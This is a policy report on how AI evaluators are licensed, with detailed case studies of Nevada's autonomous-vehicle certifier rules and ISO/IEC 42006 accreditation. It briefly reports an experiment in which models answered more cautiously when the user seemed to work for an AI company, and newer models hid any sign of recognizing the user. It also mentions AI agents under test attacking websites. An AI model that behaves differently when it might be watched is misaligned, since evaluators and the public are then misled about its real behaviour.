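# What licensing criteria for AI evaluators test for: honesty, competence or solvency

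## Who licenses AI evaluators, and what a license can test

An AI evaluator is an organization or person outside the developer that tests, audits or certifies an AI system. Evaluators range from commercial audit firms such as Schellman to nonprofit laboratories such as Transluce. Laws and standards also call them auditors or certifiers, and several American states call an officially recognized evaluator an independent verification organization (IVO). A license, in the broad sense, is any official permission or recognition that an evaluator needs to work or to give its findings legal effect. Some criteria for getting a license concern honesty (the evaluator reports what it found even when that costs it money), some competence (it can find the faults in a system) and some solvency (it can pay for harm its errors cause and stay in business).

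The market for this work has grown ahead of any check on its quality. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British market for AI assurance, the checking and vouching for AI systems, at 524 companies, about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of it. Whittaker's *AI assurance*, a summary of the government's research, gives 84 specialist companies, up from 17 in an earlier count. The government calls the quality of what the market sells "currently unclear". UKAS, the national accreditation service, has not accredited any of the organizations that certify skill in AI assurance. BSI (2025), the national standards body, which also sells certification, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, many of them AI developers.

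In the United States, demand for outside AI evaluators rose sharply in 2026. After AI agents under test attacked business and government websites, the heads of leading AI companies committed to outside audits, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). A White House accord of September 29 calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai, the head of Schellman, objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies and what independence requires (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to answer them for that state.

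### From the licensing body to the AI system

A licensing body examines the evaluator, the evaluator examines the AI system, and buyers, regulators and the public rely on the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the licensing body's job as deciding which organizations qualify and checking that they still do. The body can be part of a regulatory agency or stand alone, and it need not have statutory power. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, notes that an accreditation body can draw its authority from government, contracts or market acceptance.

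The same vocabulary distinguishes certification from accreditation. Certification is an independent third party's statement that a system, product, person or organization meets stated requirements. Accreditation is a third party's statement about the evaluator, a "formal demonstration of its competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in particular activities. That definition does not include ability to pay. An accreditation body may never see the AI system a buyer cares about, so a license adds to the buyer's confidence only to the extent that the licensing body has learned how the evaluator works.

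Kalkar and her co-authors observe that the companies building the most advanced models largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public reads. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an assessment by an outside body still counts as the developer's own if that body acts for the developer and under its control. Paying the evaluator does not by itself amount to control, but a developer that also picks the tests and edits the report comes close to it, whatever the contract calls the evaluator.

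### Accreditation, certification, designation and registration

Governments can recognize evaluators in at least four ways, which differ in whom they examine and in what follows:

- Accrediting a firm: an accreditation body examines the organization for specified activities. A firm with accreditation to certify how companies manage AI has not thereby shown that it can test a model for dangerous abilities.
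- Certifying a person: a certification body assesses an individual's competence against a standard, as ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* explains. The credential describes the individual, and leaves open who at the firm signs the contract or edits the report.
- Designating a body under a law: a public authority names an evaluator for a task that the law describes. A notified body, which an EU member state designates to check products before sale, is one example. A California IVO is another, and must show expertise, independence and documented methods.
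- Registering: an authority enters the evaluator on a list. The entry may require little more than disclosure, though it gives the authority a name that it can later strike off.

The labels don't reliably show how strict a scheme is. In the British roadmap, professional registration means an assessment of a person's skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards, which is much more than an entry on a list. The word "accreditation" also has more than one meaning. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for the British communications regulator, uses it for both the assessment of products and the assessment of the organizations that assess them. Someone comparing two schemes has to check what each requires applicants to show.

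The choice also depends on how settled the field is. The UK government considered certifying or registering individuals, certifying the methods that evaluators use, and accrediting firms. It judged the market too immature for method certification or firm accreditation to deliver their full benefit, partly because accreditors have few technical standards to apply. It gave priority to building a profession. Certifying a method can also suggest a consensus that does not exist and make the method harder to change.

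### Honesty, competence and solvency

An evaluator fails on honesty if it discovers that a chatbot will give working instructions for breaking into a bank's network, but leaves this out of its report so that the developer will hire it again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, told CalMatters that evaluators say they have to be "careful" because they want companies to let them back in. Her remark is secondhand and describes pressure, not a proven omission. But honesty criteria have to address that pressure, because the company that may dislike a finding also controls the evaluator's next contract.

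An honest evaluator can still fail through lack of competence. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment from August 2026 in which Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user, but newer ones no longer do. An evaluator who tests only under an identity that makes the model more cautious could therefore miss a fault that ordinary users will encounter, and certify the system in good faith.

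Solvency matters when a certificate is wrong and someone is harmed. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system for sorting emergency patients because it is certified, and the system harms patients. If the issuer is a shell company with no assets or insurance, it can't compensate them. A similar concern has arisen over security certificates. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer deepdelver alleged that auditors serving customers of the compliance company Delve rubber-stamped reports and operated through empty American shell companies. American Bazaar reported Delve's reply that it issues no reports and that the auditors in its network are independent, accredited firms. Companies that relied on such certificates may be liable if they are flawed, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

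A certificate does not entitle an injured party to compensation, because under the ISO/IEC vocabulary a statement of conformity gives no contractual or other legal guarantee by itself. A solvency criterion therefore helps that party only where a contract or a law also gives them a claim. Even then, it does not correct the original error, and the hospital in the example would get money only after the harm.

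Conflict-of-interest rules belong under honesty, but they only limit incentives to be dishonest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing leading AI companies, recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. It doesn't recommend a ban for everyone because that might leave too few experts. Such a rule removes one reason to soften a report, but it doesn't show what the auditor does when other reasons remain, such as the fee, the hope of being invited back, or friendships formed while working in the developer's office. A dishonest auditor can therefore pass the test by owning no shares, while someone too scrupulous to be influenced by their shares still fails. To learn about character, a licensing body would need evidence of conduct, such as whether the evaluator has published findings that lost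 the evaluator a client or made false statements to an earlier regulator.

### How to read a licensing scheme

Each clause of a licensing scheme can be classified by whether it serves honesty, competence or solvency, how the applicant must show compliance, and what happens on breach. How the applicant must show compliance is the grade of evidence, which can differ greatly for the same criterion.

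| Grade of evidence | Honesty | Competence | Solvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared: the applicant says so | Signed statement that it has no financial ties to the developer | Statement that its staff have the right expertise | Statement that it can meet claims |
| Documented: the applicant files papers | Ownership records, conflict-of-interest policy | Résumés, written test methods | Insurance policy, audited accounts |
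| Observed: the licensing body sees for itself | Its staff attend the meeting where the developer comments on a draft report | Its staff watch an audit | It confirms with the insurer that the policy is in force |
| Measured: the licensing body compares results with known answers | It checks whether faults known to the evaluator appear in the report | It supplies systems with known faults and counts how many the evaluator finds | Little use, since nobody knows future claims in advance |

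Documents are good evidence of solvency, because an insurer or a bank vouches for them. They are weaker evidence of competence, because an applicant who couldn't find any serious faults can still submit a well-written test method.

The consequences of breaching a clause range from none to correction, a fine, suspension or withdrawal. Suspension restricts a license temporarily, and withdrawal revokes it. A clause that names no consequence may still matter in court or to a client, but the licensing body has no stated way to enforce it.

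The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzed that bill in July, before its final amendments. It listed five matters that a state commission would have to consider before suspending or ending an auditor's registration. Material misrepresentations in reports and conflicts of interest concern honesty. Failure to follow appropriate standards mostly concerns competence. Poor documentation weakens the evidence on both. The last item, conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's "integrity, objectivity, or competence", also covers both. None of the five concerns the ability to pay. Losing registration is serious, but the commission would first have to find out about the breach, and an auditor's own file is unlikely to disclose a fault that the auditor never noticed.

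### False passes and wrongful failures

A reliable evaluator rarely certifies a system that does not meet the requirements (a false pass) or refuses one that does (a wrongful failure). Its false-pass rate is the share of non-conforming systems it certifies, and its wrongful-failure rate is the share of conforming systems it refuses. Both rates are necessary because an evaluator that refused every system would never issue a false pass but would be useless.

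Measurement scientists have long worked with the same pair of errors. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to deciding whether an item meets a specification, calls a false pass consumer's risk and a wrongful failure producer's risk, after the party each one harms. In AI evaluation, a wrongful failure harms the developer, which is often also the evaluator's client and has good reason to complain. The people harmed by a false pass usually have no contract with the evaluator and may never learn that an evaluation took place. Complaints to a licensing body therefore underrepresent an evaluator's false passes.

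Neither rate means anything without a fixed requirement. Kalkar and her co-authors want evaluators to state, with each finding, the version of the system, its permitted uses and whatever the evaluator left out. A certificate with a narrow scope can be accurate and still mislead. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a small scope and issues a favorable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. Better testing within the same scope would not fix this, because the fault is in the scope or the wording.

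### How much a license reveals

The value of a license depends on whom the criteria keep out. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 applicants are reliable, meaning that their false-pass and wrongful-failure rates both stay under the licensing body's limits. A lenient set of criteria and a strict one each admit 95% of the reliable applicants, but the lenient set also admits 70% of the others, while the strict set admits 30%.

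| | Lenient criteria | Strict criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable applicants admitted (of 60) | 57 | 57 |
| Unreliable applicants admitted (of 40) | 28 | 12 |
| License holders | 85 | 69 |
| Share of license holders who are reliable | 67% | 83% |

In general, if a share r of applicants is reliable, and the criteria admit a share a of these and a share b of the rest, then the reliable share of license holders is ra / (ra + (1 − r)b). Without licensing, a client who picked an applicant at random would have a 60% chance of getting a reliable one. The lenient criteria raise that to 67%, a small gain for a procedure that every applicant has to go through. Admitting more of the reliable applicants would hardly help, since even if the lenient criteria admitted all 60 of them, the share would reach only 68%.

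The share of license holders who are reliable also depends on the share of applicants who are, which nobody knows for AI evaluators. If only 30 of the 100 applicants were reliable, 58% of license holders would be reliable under the strict criteria and 37% under the lenient ones. The lenient license would then give official standing mostly to unreliable evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns of a related danger, that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

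The calculation covers only who gets a license. A clause with a real penalty may also change how license holders behave afterwards, and strict criteria do some harm when they turn away good applicants in a field short of them. As an entry test, though, a criterion is useful only to the extent that it screens out unreliable applicants. If every applicant can sign a code of ethics and the licensing body never checks compliance, requiring the signature leaves the share of reliable evaluators at 60%.

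## Nevada's license for companies that certify self-driving vehicles

Nevada licenses companies to certify self-driving vehicles. The rules are only a few pages long and treat honesty, competence and solvency very unevenly. Under *Chapter 482A* of the Nevada Administrative Code, nobody may operate an autonomous vehicle on the state's highways until the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has received a certificate of compliance for it. A licensed "autonomous vehicle certification facility" may issue this certificate, but so may the company that made the vehicle or its driving system.

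The certificate states that the vehicle meets a few requirements in Chapter 482A of the Nevada Revised Statutes. The vehicle must be able to obey traffic law. If it sometimes needs a human to take over, it must also have a way to switch the automated system on and off, an indicator that shows when the system is driving, and an alert for when the system fails. A fully autonomous vehicle must instead be able to reach a reasonably safe state after a failure, for example by stopping. A certifier can check a switch or an indicator by sitting in the car, but needs equipment, time and skill to find out whether the car obeys traffic law in heavy rain or stops safely when its sensors fail at highway speed.

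### What each clause tests

The license rules are in sections 482A.200 to 482A.290 of the administrative code. The first only defines the license holder.

| Section | Requirement | What it tests | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 482A.210 | Nonrefundable $300 fee | None of the three | Payment |
| 482A.210 | Surety bond or cash deposit of $500,000 | Solvency | Documented; with cash, the DMV holds the money |
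| 482A.210 | Applicants certify that they have the necessary knowledge and expertise | Competence | Declared |
| 482A.210 | The DMV may inspect the facility and ask for a demonstration | Competence | Observed, if the DMV chooses |
| 482A.220 | One-year license for one facility, on public display, with its number on invoices | None of the three | Not applicable |
| 482A.230 | Main office in Nevada; records of certified vehicles open to inspection | Mostly honesty | Documented |
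| 482A.240 | Access to financial records | Mostly solvency | Documented, if the DMV asks |
| 482A.250 | No evidence of unfitness, such as vehicle-tax fraud, forged title papers or other fraud | Honesty | Past conduct; no set check |
| 482A.260 | No conviction for fraud or dishonesty; no material misstatement in the application | Honesty | Past conduct; no set check |
| 482A.260 | No unpaid court judgment arising from the facility's work | Solvency | Court record; no set check |
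| 482A.270 | Right to a hearing | None of the three | Not applicable |
| 482A.280 and 482A.290 | Child-support statement; suspension after a court order | None of the three | Declared, then a court order |

Every applicant has to pay the fee, put up the $500,000, sign the statement of expertise and file the child-support statement. Most of the rest is at the DMV's discretion. It may inspect, ask for financial records or refuse an applicant with a fraud conviction. But it must refuse applicants who admit that they are violating a child-support order and have no approved repayment plan. That rule is unrelated to certifying cars and comes from a federal law that makes states restrict licenses over unpaid child support.

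The bond is the hardest of the four requirements to meet and the only one that relates to the harm a bad certificate can do, but the code does not specify what it guarantees or who may claim on it. By contrast, Chapter 487 of the Nevada Revised Statutes requires a bond of only $10,000 from a body shop, but makes it conditional on honest and lawful business and lets an injured customer apply to the DMV's director for compensation from it. The certification bond is 50 times as large, yet the code gives someone hit by a wrongly certified car no way to claim on it, unless the bond's own wording provides one. It is also only a tenth of the $5 million in insurance, bond or cash that Nevada requires from companies that test self-driving cars on its roads.

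The honesty clauses concern what the applicant has already done. Several cover acts that a vehicle certifier would rarely have a chance to commit, such as forging an owner's signature to release an abandoned car. The broader clause on fraud covers misrepresenting a material fact, whether on purpose or through gross negligence, and could apply to a facility that certifies cars it never examined. The rules don't address conflicts of interest, so a carmaker could own the facility that certifies its cars, or switch to another facility after an unwelcome finding, without breaking any of them.

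The certifier rules also don't explain how the DMV would learn about an applicant's past. An application to run a body shop includes fingerprints, under *NRS 487.630* (2020) in the Nevada Revised Statutes. Car dealers must submit fingerprints for each principal and a personal history covering five years of employment, according to the Nevada DMV's *Dealer, Distributor, Lessor, Manufacturer, Peer to Peer, and Rebuilder Information*. The certifier rules mention neither fingerprints nor a personal history, though the DMV could ask for them on its application form.

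Applicants show competence by signing a form that says they have the "necessary knowledge and expertise". The code does not define that phrase, and it sets no requirements for staff, equipment or test methods. A retired mechanic with $500,000 in the bank and no experience of automated driving could sign in good faith. The signature screens out only people who know they are unqualified and are unwilling to lie about it. Knowingly falsifying the application is a gross misdemeanor, and the DMV can impose a fine of up to $2,500 for any breach of the rules, but neither penalty does much to deter applicants who sincerely overrate themselves.

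If the DMV does inspect, it can ask the applicant to demonstrate how the facility will certify vehicles. This is better evidence than a signature, because a facility with no test equipment would struggle to give a convincing demonstration. But the demonstration covers the procedure, and DMV staff would need some expertise to judge it. The rules do not provide for testing whether the facility can find a hidden fault in a car, such as a disconnected failure alert.

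The license lasts a year, and renewal adds little because the holder submits the same kind of application. The facility must keep records of its certifications, including the year, make, model and identification number of each vehicle it has certified. The DMV could use these details to trace a crashed car to its certifier. However, the code does not list test results or refusals among the required entries, so those entries alone would not be enough to work out how often the facility wrongly passes or fails a vehicle.

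The DMV can suspend, revoke or refuse to renew a license on any of the honesty and solvency grounds. The holder then has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which normally takes place within 90 days. The DMV can also suspend a license temporarily before a hearing when the public interest requires it. Certifying vehicles that did not meet the requirements is not itself one of the grounds. The DMV would have to treat such a case as fraud or a willful violation, which might not cover a facility that was only careless.

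### Rules borrowed from body shops

The license's origin helps explain the clauses on titles and taxes. The Nevada DMV's *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011), an early draft, placed the license in chapter 487 of the administrative code, which corresponds to the statute on wreckers, garages and body shops. The $300 fee and the requirements to display the license on the wall, put its number on invoices and keep records by make and model all have close equivalents in the body-shop law. Six of the nine entries in the Nevada Revised Statutes' list of conduct that shows unfitness also reappear almost word for word in the certifier rules.

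The DMV left out the entries on stolen vehicles and undelivered salvage titles, which would have been of little use. It also left out an entry on people who had owned or managed a wrecking business that lost its license. A version of that entry for certifiers would have helped stop the owners of a discredited facility from coming back under a new company name. The certifier rules let the DMV ignore a new application from a person who has broken them, but not one from that person's former partners or managers.

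The body-shop law is stricter about the quality of work than the certifier rules are. A body shop can lose its license for an "improper, careless or negligent inspection" of a salvage vehicle (one that an insurer has written off or that has comparable damage). The law also offers body shops an optional higher grade, the Class A certificate. To get it, a shop must be able to take computer-verified measurements in three dimensions, employ a certified welding technician, give its staff continuing training and be inspected by the DMV. These provisions date from 2007. When the DMV wrote the certifier rules four years later, it had this model for testing competence in the same chapter but did not use it, perhaps because nobody yet knew what equipment or training a certifier of self-driving cars should have.

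### From proof of expertise to a signature

The first version of the license required more than a signature. The Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012) required applicants to submit whatever proof of their knowledge and expertise the DMV considered necessary. The DMV could therefore have demanded résumés, test methods or sample reports.

In those years, the state also examined the technology itself. A company that wanted to test self-driving cars on public roads had to prove that its cars had driven at least 10,000 miles in autonomous mode and demonstrate the technology to the DMV for approval. Cars for sale needed a certificate that covered more items than today's, including a device that saved sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. Carmakers could already issue this certificate themselves in 2012, so self-certification was part of the Nevada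 scheme from the start.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) removed the DMV's duty to set minimum safety standards for autonomous vehicles and barred regulations that add requirements for operating or testing them. It also extended self-certification to developers of driving systems, such as a software company that fits its product into another firm's cars. Certification by a licensed facility remained as a third option.

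In 2018 the DMV amended its rules to match the 2017 act, and required applicants only to certify their own expertise rather than prove it. This lowered the evidence of competence from documented to declared, while the bond stayed at $500,000. The act did not call for this change. Its ban on extra requirements covers the operation and testing of vehicles, and it expressly allows the DMV to license certification facilities. The DMV may have considered a certifier's expertise less important once every maker and developer could do without a certifier.

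### Whether Nevada ever licensed a certifier

No known public record shows that Nevada ever licensed a certification facility. The Nevada DMV's February 2026 presentation, *Autonomous Vehicles*, describes self-certification by manufacturers and developers and does not mention licensed facilities. The DMV's web page *Register a Vehicle* lists application packets for manufacturers and developers but none for certifiers. The DMV's general business license form has boxes for body shops, wreckers, emission stations and driving schools but none for vehicle certifiers. This omission is weak evidence, because companies that test self-driving cars use a separate form and certifiers might too.

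A license could still exist without a public file. Since 2018 the Nevada Administrative Code has required the DMV to keep documents about the licensing of these facilities confidential unless the company that submitted them consents or a court orders their release. This secrecy is itself a flaw, since it would prevent a buyer or researcher from checking what evidence the DMV used to license a certifier.

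Companies have little reason to apply for the license, because a maker can certify its own cars for ordinary operation without paying the DMV a fee or posting a bond. A certification facility would have to put up $500,000 to sell makers a document they can write themselves. Its remaining customers would be people such as the owner of a converted car that neither its maker nor its developer had certified, and there are probably few of them. So Nevada provides no evidence on whether a bond, a clean record and a signature identify reliable certifiers. It does suggest that entry criteria matter little where the law gives developers no reason to use a licensed evaluator.

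Self-certification now covers a growing business. The maker or developer sends in a packet for each make, model and year, and the DMV reviews it and issues a document that it also calls a "Certificate of Compliance". The DMV says it does not test or certify vehicles, but a passenger could easily take the certificate to mean that the state has found the car safe. A certificate for each make, model and year is also a poor fit for a product whose behavior can change with a software update. The DMV processed Tesla's application to test cars in nine days, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

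In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved applications from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to carry paying passengers in driverless cars around Las Vegas, with up to 7,000 vehicles between them in the first year. The authority's conditions include vehicle inspection documents, insurance and crash reports. Its announcement does not mention certificates from licensed facilities.

### Other American states and Germany

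Nevada appears to be the only American state that licenses outside certifiers of automated vehicles. California, Texas and Arizona, which all have driverless taxis on their roads, rely on statements from the companies themselves. In California, the manufacturer applies for a permit and certifies that its vehicles meet the state's requirements. The California DMV's 2015 draft rules would have required a demonstration test by a third-party organization, but the final rules of 2018 left this out. Texas and Arizona ask for written statements that the vehicle can obey traffic law and reach a safe state if its system fails. American carmakers also certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards.

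Germany, like the rest of the European Union, requires official approval before a new type of vehicle goes on sale. The manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and a technical service, an outside testing organization such as TÜV SÜD, carries out or witnesses the tests and reports the results. The authority then decides whether to grant approval. Under the EU's 2018 vehicle-approval regulation, an organization can become a technical service only after its skills, procedures and independence have been assessed, largely against international standards for laboratories and inspection bodies. Germany therefore requires better evidence of competence than Nevada does, and it has an explicit independence rule. Technical services also have steady work, because manufacturers cannot get approval without test reports. They still face commercial pressure, because the manufacturer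 usually chooses and pays them.

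## ISO standards and the accreditation of AI certifiers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the international standards for certifiers, laboratories and inspection bodies, many of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It does not accredit anyone. A firm that wants accreditation to certify how companies manage AI applies to an accreditation body, usually a national one such as ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain or NABCB in India. If an evaluator calls itself "ISO-accredited", a buyer should ask which body accredited it and for what.

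A company that develops, sells or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to manage its AI. To be accredited, a firm that certifies companies against 42001 must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO published in July 2025 to add requirements specific to AI (ISO, 2025).

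### How accreditation bodies check one another

Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and check one another's compliance through peer evaluation. *Peer evaluator*, a page by IAAC, the regional association for the Americas, says that evaluators read the accreditation body's documents, watch its staff assess an applicant on site and examine how it reaches its decisions. Bodies that pass can sign an agreement to accept one another's accreditations, an idea the Swiss government summarizes as "Accredited once – accepted everywhere" (SECO, *The accreditation network*).

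Since January 1, 2026, a single association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI, 2026), has run the worldwide agreement. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), it took over the work of two older associations, one for laboratory accreditation and one for the accreditation of certifiers. ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, counts 156 accreditation bodies among the first members. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, was still waiting in 2026 for changes to the association's founding documents, and the economics ministry will decide whether DAkkS joins.

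Peer evaluation makes it more likely that accreditation bodies in New Delhi and Milwaukee follow the same procedure. It provides much less evidence that the procedure picks out good certifiers, because the evaluators check the accreditation body against ISO/IEC 17011 and do not repeat the certifiers' audits. The certifiers examine only a company's procedures, so the company may be the only one that ever tests the AI system.

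### What the clauses test

The full text of 42006 costs 159 Swiss francs, but a free sample from ISO (2025) includes all the clauses on impartiality, liability and competence. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the form Indian assessors use to review an applicant's documents, sets out the clauses of 42006 alongside those of 17021-1. The applicant notes where its manual covers each requirement, and the assessors enter yes or no.

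| Clause | Requirement | What it tests | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | No consulting or internal audits for certification clients; a process for finding and handling conflicts of interest | Honesty | Documented |
| 5.3 | Insurance or another arrangement to cover liabilities | Solvency | Documented |
| 5.3 | Review of income sources for pressure on impartiality | Honesty | Documented |
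| 7.1.2 | Certifier defines what its staff must know for each task | Competence | Documented |
| 7.1.3 | Auditors know AI, the relevant law and the client's business | Competence | Documented; partly observed in a witnessed audit |
| 7.2.2 | Education, work experience, training and past audits | Competence | Documented |
| 9.1.4 | Enough audit time, by a set calculation | Competence | Documented |
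| 9.5.1 | People who did not carry out the audit decide on the certificate | Honesty | Documented |

The accreditation body's assessors also visit the certifier's office, where they can compare the paperwork with client files. None of the clauses in the table requires measured evidence.

The ISO rules on impartiality are far stricter than Nevada's, which don't address conflicts of interest. Under 17021-1, a certifier may not offer consulting on management systems to anyone, or carry out internal audits for its certified clients. For 42001 clients, 42006 extends the consulting ban to information security, data protection and risk management. It also forbids certifiers to evade the internal audit ban by calling the audits inspections or assessments. An employee who has advised a client normally has to wait two years before auditing it. The certifier must look for conflicts in its ownership,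 finances and sales commissions, and consult interested parties, such as consumer organizations, about them.

Auditing and consulting can be hard to tell apart. A certifier may teach public courses and check whether a client is ready for its audit, but may not recommend specific solutions. BSI, for example, lists AI training courses, AI performance assessments and "Pre-Certification / Certification" for 42001 among its services. All of these can comply with the rules, depending on what the staff tell a client before the audit. An accreditation assessor can learn this only from the files or by being present.

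The rules do not remove the main commercial pressure on a certifier, which is that the client chooses it, pays its fees and can switch to another. The certifier must demonstrate that this pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but the only evidence it can easily produce is a written analysis of the risk. It must also keep what it learns confidential, unless it has told the client it will publish the information or the law requires its release. Auditors who find an immediate and significant danger must report it to the client and, if possible, to their own firm, but the standard does not require them to warn a regulator or the public.

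**Liability and financing.** ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "adequate arrangements" for liability, such as insurance or reserves. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the certifier must have an insurance contract or an alternative that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to its clients' annual revenue. Neither clause sets a sum or a ratio, so the accreditation body has to judge what is enough. Revenue is also a rough guide to danger, since a start-up with few sales may release a model that helps people build weapons, while a supermarket chain with billions in sales uses AI to forecast demand.

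A note to the clause limits the cover to liability for breaches of organizational obligations under 42001 and explicitly excludes product liability. In the earlier example of a hospital whose certified AI system harmed emergency patients, the certifier could therefore be fully insured under 42006, but its policy might still not pay.

**Generic and specific technical competence.** Clause 7.1.2 lets certifiers set much of the competence standard themselves. A certifier must define what its staff need to know, and in how much depth, to review applications, conduct audits, and review reports and decide on certificates. It must do the same for each technical area, such as computer vision or fraud detection. Accreditation does not always distinguish between these areas. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) does not divide accreditation by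 sector, so a certifier that knows only chatbots would get the same Indian accreditation as one that knows medical imaging.

Clause 7.1.3 lists what auditors must know. Each auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, and must know the risks of the client's line of business. The team as a whole must also know about risk assessment, data quality, bias and machine learning methods, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Tracing harm in this way is demanding, and is the skill on the list closest to finding a real fault. But the list does not include running tests on a model, so a team could meet every requirement even if none of its members had ever tried to make a model misbehave.

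**Demonstration of knowledge and experience.** Clause 7.2.2 has the most concrete requirements. An auditor needs:

- an education equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- ten days of auditing, or three complete audits of management systems, within the past five years.

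The clause does not define work "related to AI systems", so either a year of training models or a year of writing a bank's chatbot policy could count. Past audits can concern any management system, including one for product quality. A team leader needs more audit experience, partly under a supervisor who has conducted at least three audits against 42001. During a transition period to the end of 2027, audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, can count in place of these. An accredited team may therefore have a leader who has never taken part in a 42001 audit.

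ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires a competent person to observe each new auditor at work, and the certifier must then periodically evaluate every auditor on site. These observations are better evidence of competence than a résumé, but the certifier is assessing its own staff, and the accreditation body mostly sees only the records. The standard also requires certifiers to demonstrate that their methods of evaluating staff are effective. It doesn't specify how, but a certifier could use proficiency tests in which auditors examine cases with known faults.

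### From application to surveillance

ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) describes the accreditation procedure in detail, and ANAB still follows the same outline. An application has five main steps:

1. **Documents.** The applicant shows that it is a legal entity with a suitable structure, pays a nonrefundable fee and uploads its procedures for the standard it wants to certify against. ANAB announces the application and takes public comments for 30 days. An assessor who is competent in the standard then reviews the documents.
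2. **Office assessment.** Assessors go through the applicant's records, either at its office or remotely. By this point the applicant must have taken at least one client all the way from application to a draft certificate. It must also have audited its own operations.
3. **Witnessed audit.** ANAB's assessors watch the applicant's team audit a client in two stages. Stage 1 covers the design of the client's management system and its readiness for a full audit, and stage 2 covers how the system works in practice. ANAB sends as many assessors as the team has auditors.
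4. **Decision.** Once the applicant has corrected any failings, a subcommittee of ANAB's accreditation committee votes. It has access to all the assessment reports and the applicant's replies.
5. **Surveillance.** ANAB normally repeats the office assessment every year and witnesses at least one audit a year for each standard. Accreditation lasts up to five years, after which the certifier needs a full reassessment.

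If ANAB suspends a certifier's accreditation for a standard, the certifier cannot issue new accredited certificates under that standard. If ANAB withdraws the whole accreditation, the certifier must withdraw the accredited certificates it has already issued.

Other accreditation bodies follow a similar sequence. In Australia and New Zealand, JASANZ's *Exploring Accreditation Standards* describes a document review followed by office and witness assessments. *AC477* (2021), from the American accreditation body IAS, requires an applicant to have at least one certified customer in each part of the scope it requests, so a new certifier may have to issue its first certificates without accreditation. ANAB, also American, accepts a draft certificate instead, which is safer for buyers.

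The witnessed audit provides the best evidence in the procedure. An assessor in the room can see whether the auditors understand an engineer's answer, and whether they ask to see the underlying records or accept a well-written policy as proof. A client that refuses to let ANAB watch its audit loses its accredited certificate and cannot get another by moving to a different ANAB-accredited certifier.

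But the auditors know that ANAB is watching. The applicant arranges suitable audits for ANAB to witness, and ANAB schedules its initial assessments about 120 days ahead. ANAB's assessors also don't know the true state of the client's management system, so a fault that both they and the auditors overlook goes unrecorded.

The number of witnessed audits also matters. Suppose a certifier's teams miss a serious fault in one out of five audits. Even if ANAB's assessors noticed every miss, a single witnessed audit would have an 80% chance of revealing nothing wrong. With five witnessed audits, one for each year of an accreditation, the chance would still be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The real chance is probably higher, because assessors miss things and auditors take more care when watched.

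### What a 42001 certificate covers

A 42001 certificate covers an organization's procedures for managing AI and does not state that anyone tested a model. Suppose a bank requires staff to check every new version of its loan-scoring model for unequal treatment of applicants. The auditor uses interviews, observation and a sample of records to find out whether this rule exists and whether staff follow it, but does not have to submit any loan applications to the model. If the bank's check is poor, a good auditor may question the risk assessment behind it, but 42006 sets no pass mark for the model.

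The company also has a large say in what the audit covers. It defines the scope in a document called the statement of applicability, though the certifier must ensure that this includes all significant processes and risks. The company can also tell the certifier that source code or raw data are too sensitive to show. The certifier must then decide whether it can still audit the system properly, and refuse to go ahead if it can't. Stage 2 checks that the company follows its own policies and objectives, so it is easier to pass if those are modest.

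The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once a year, with recertification in the third year. Between audits, the client must report anything that may affect its management system. The examples in 17021-1 are changes in ownership, management, sites, scope and procedures. New models are not listed, so a developer could release several between audits without telling its certifier, unless their contract requires notice.

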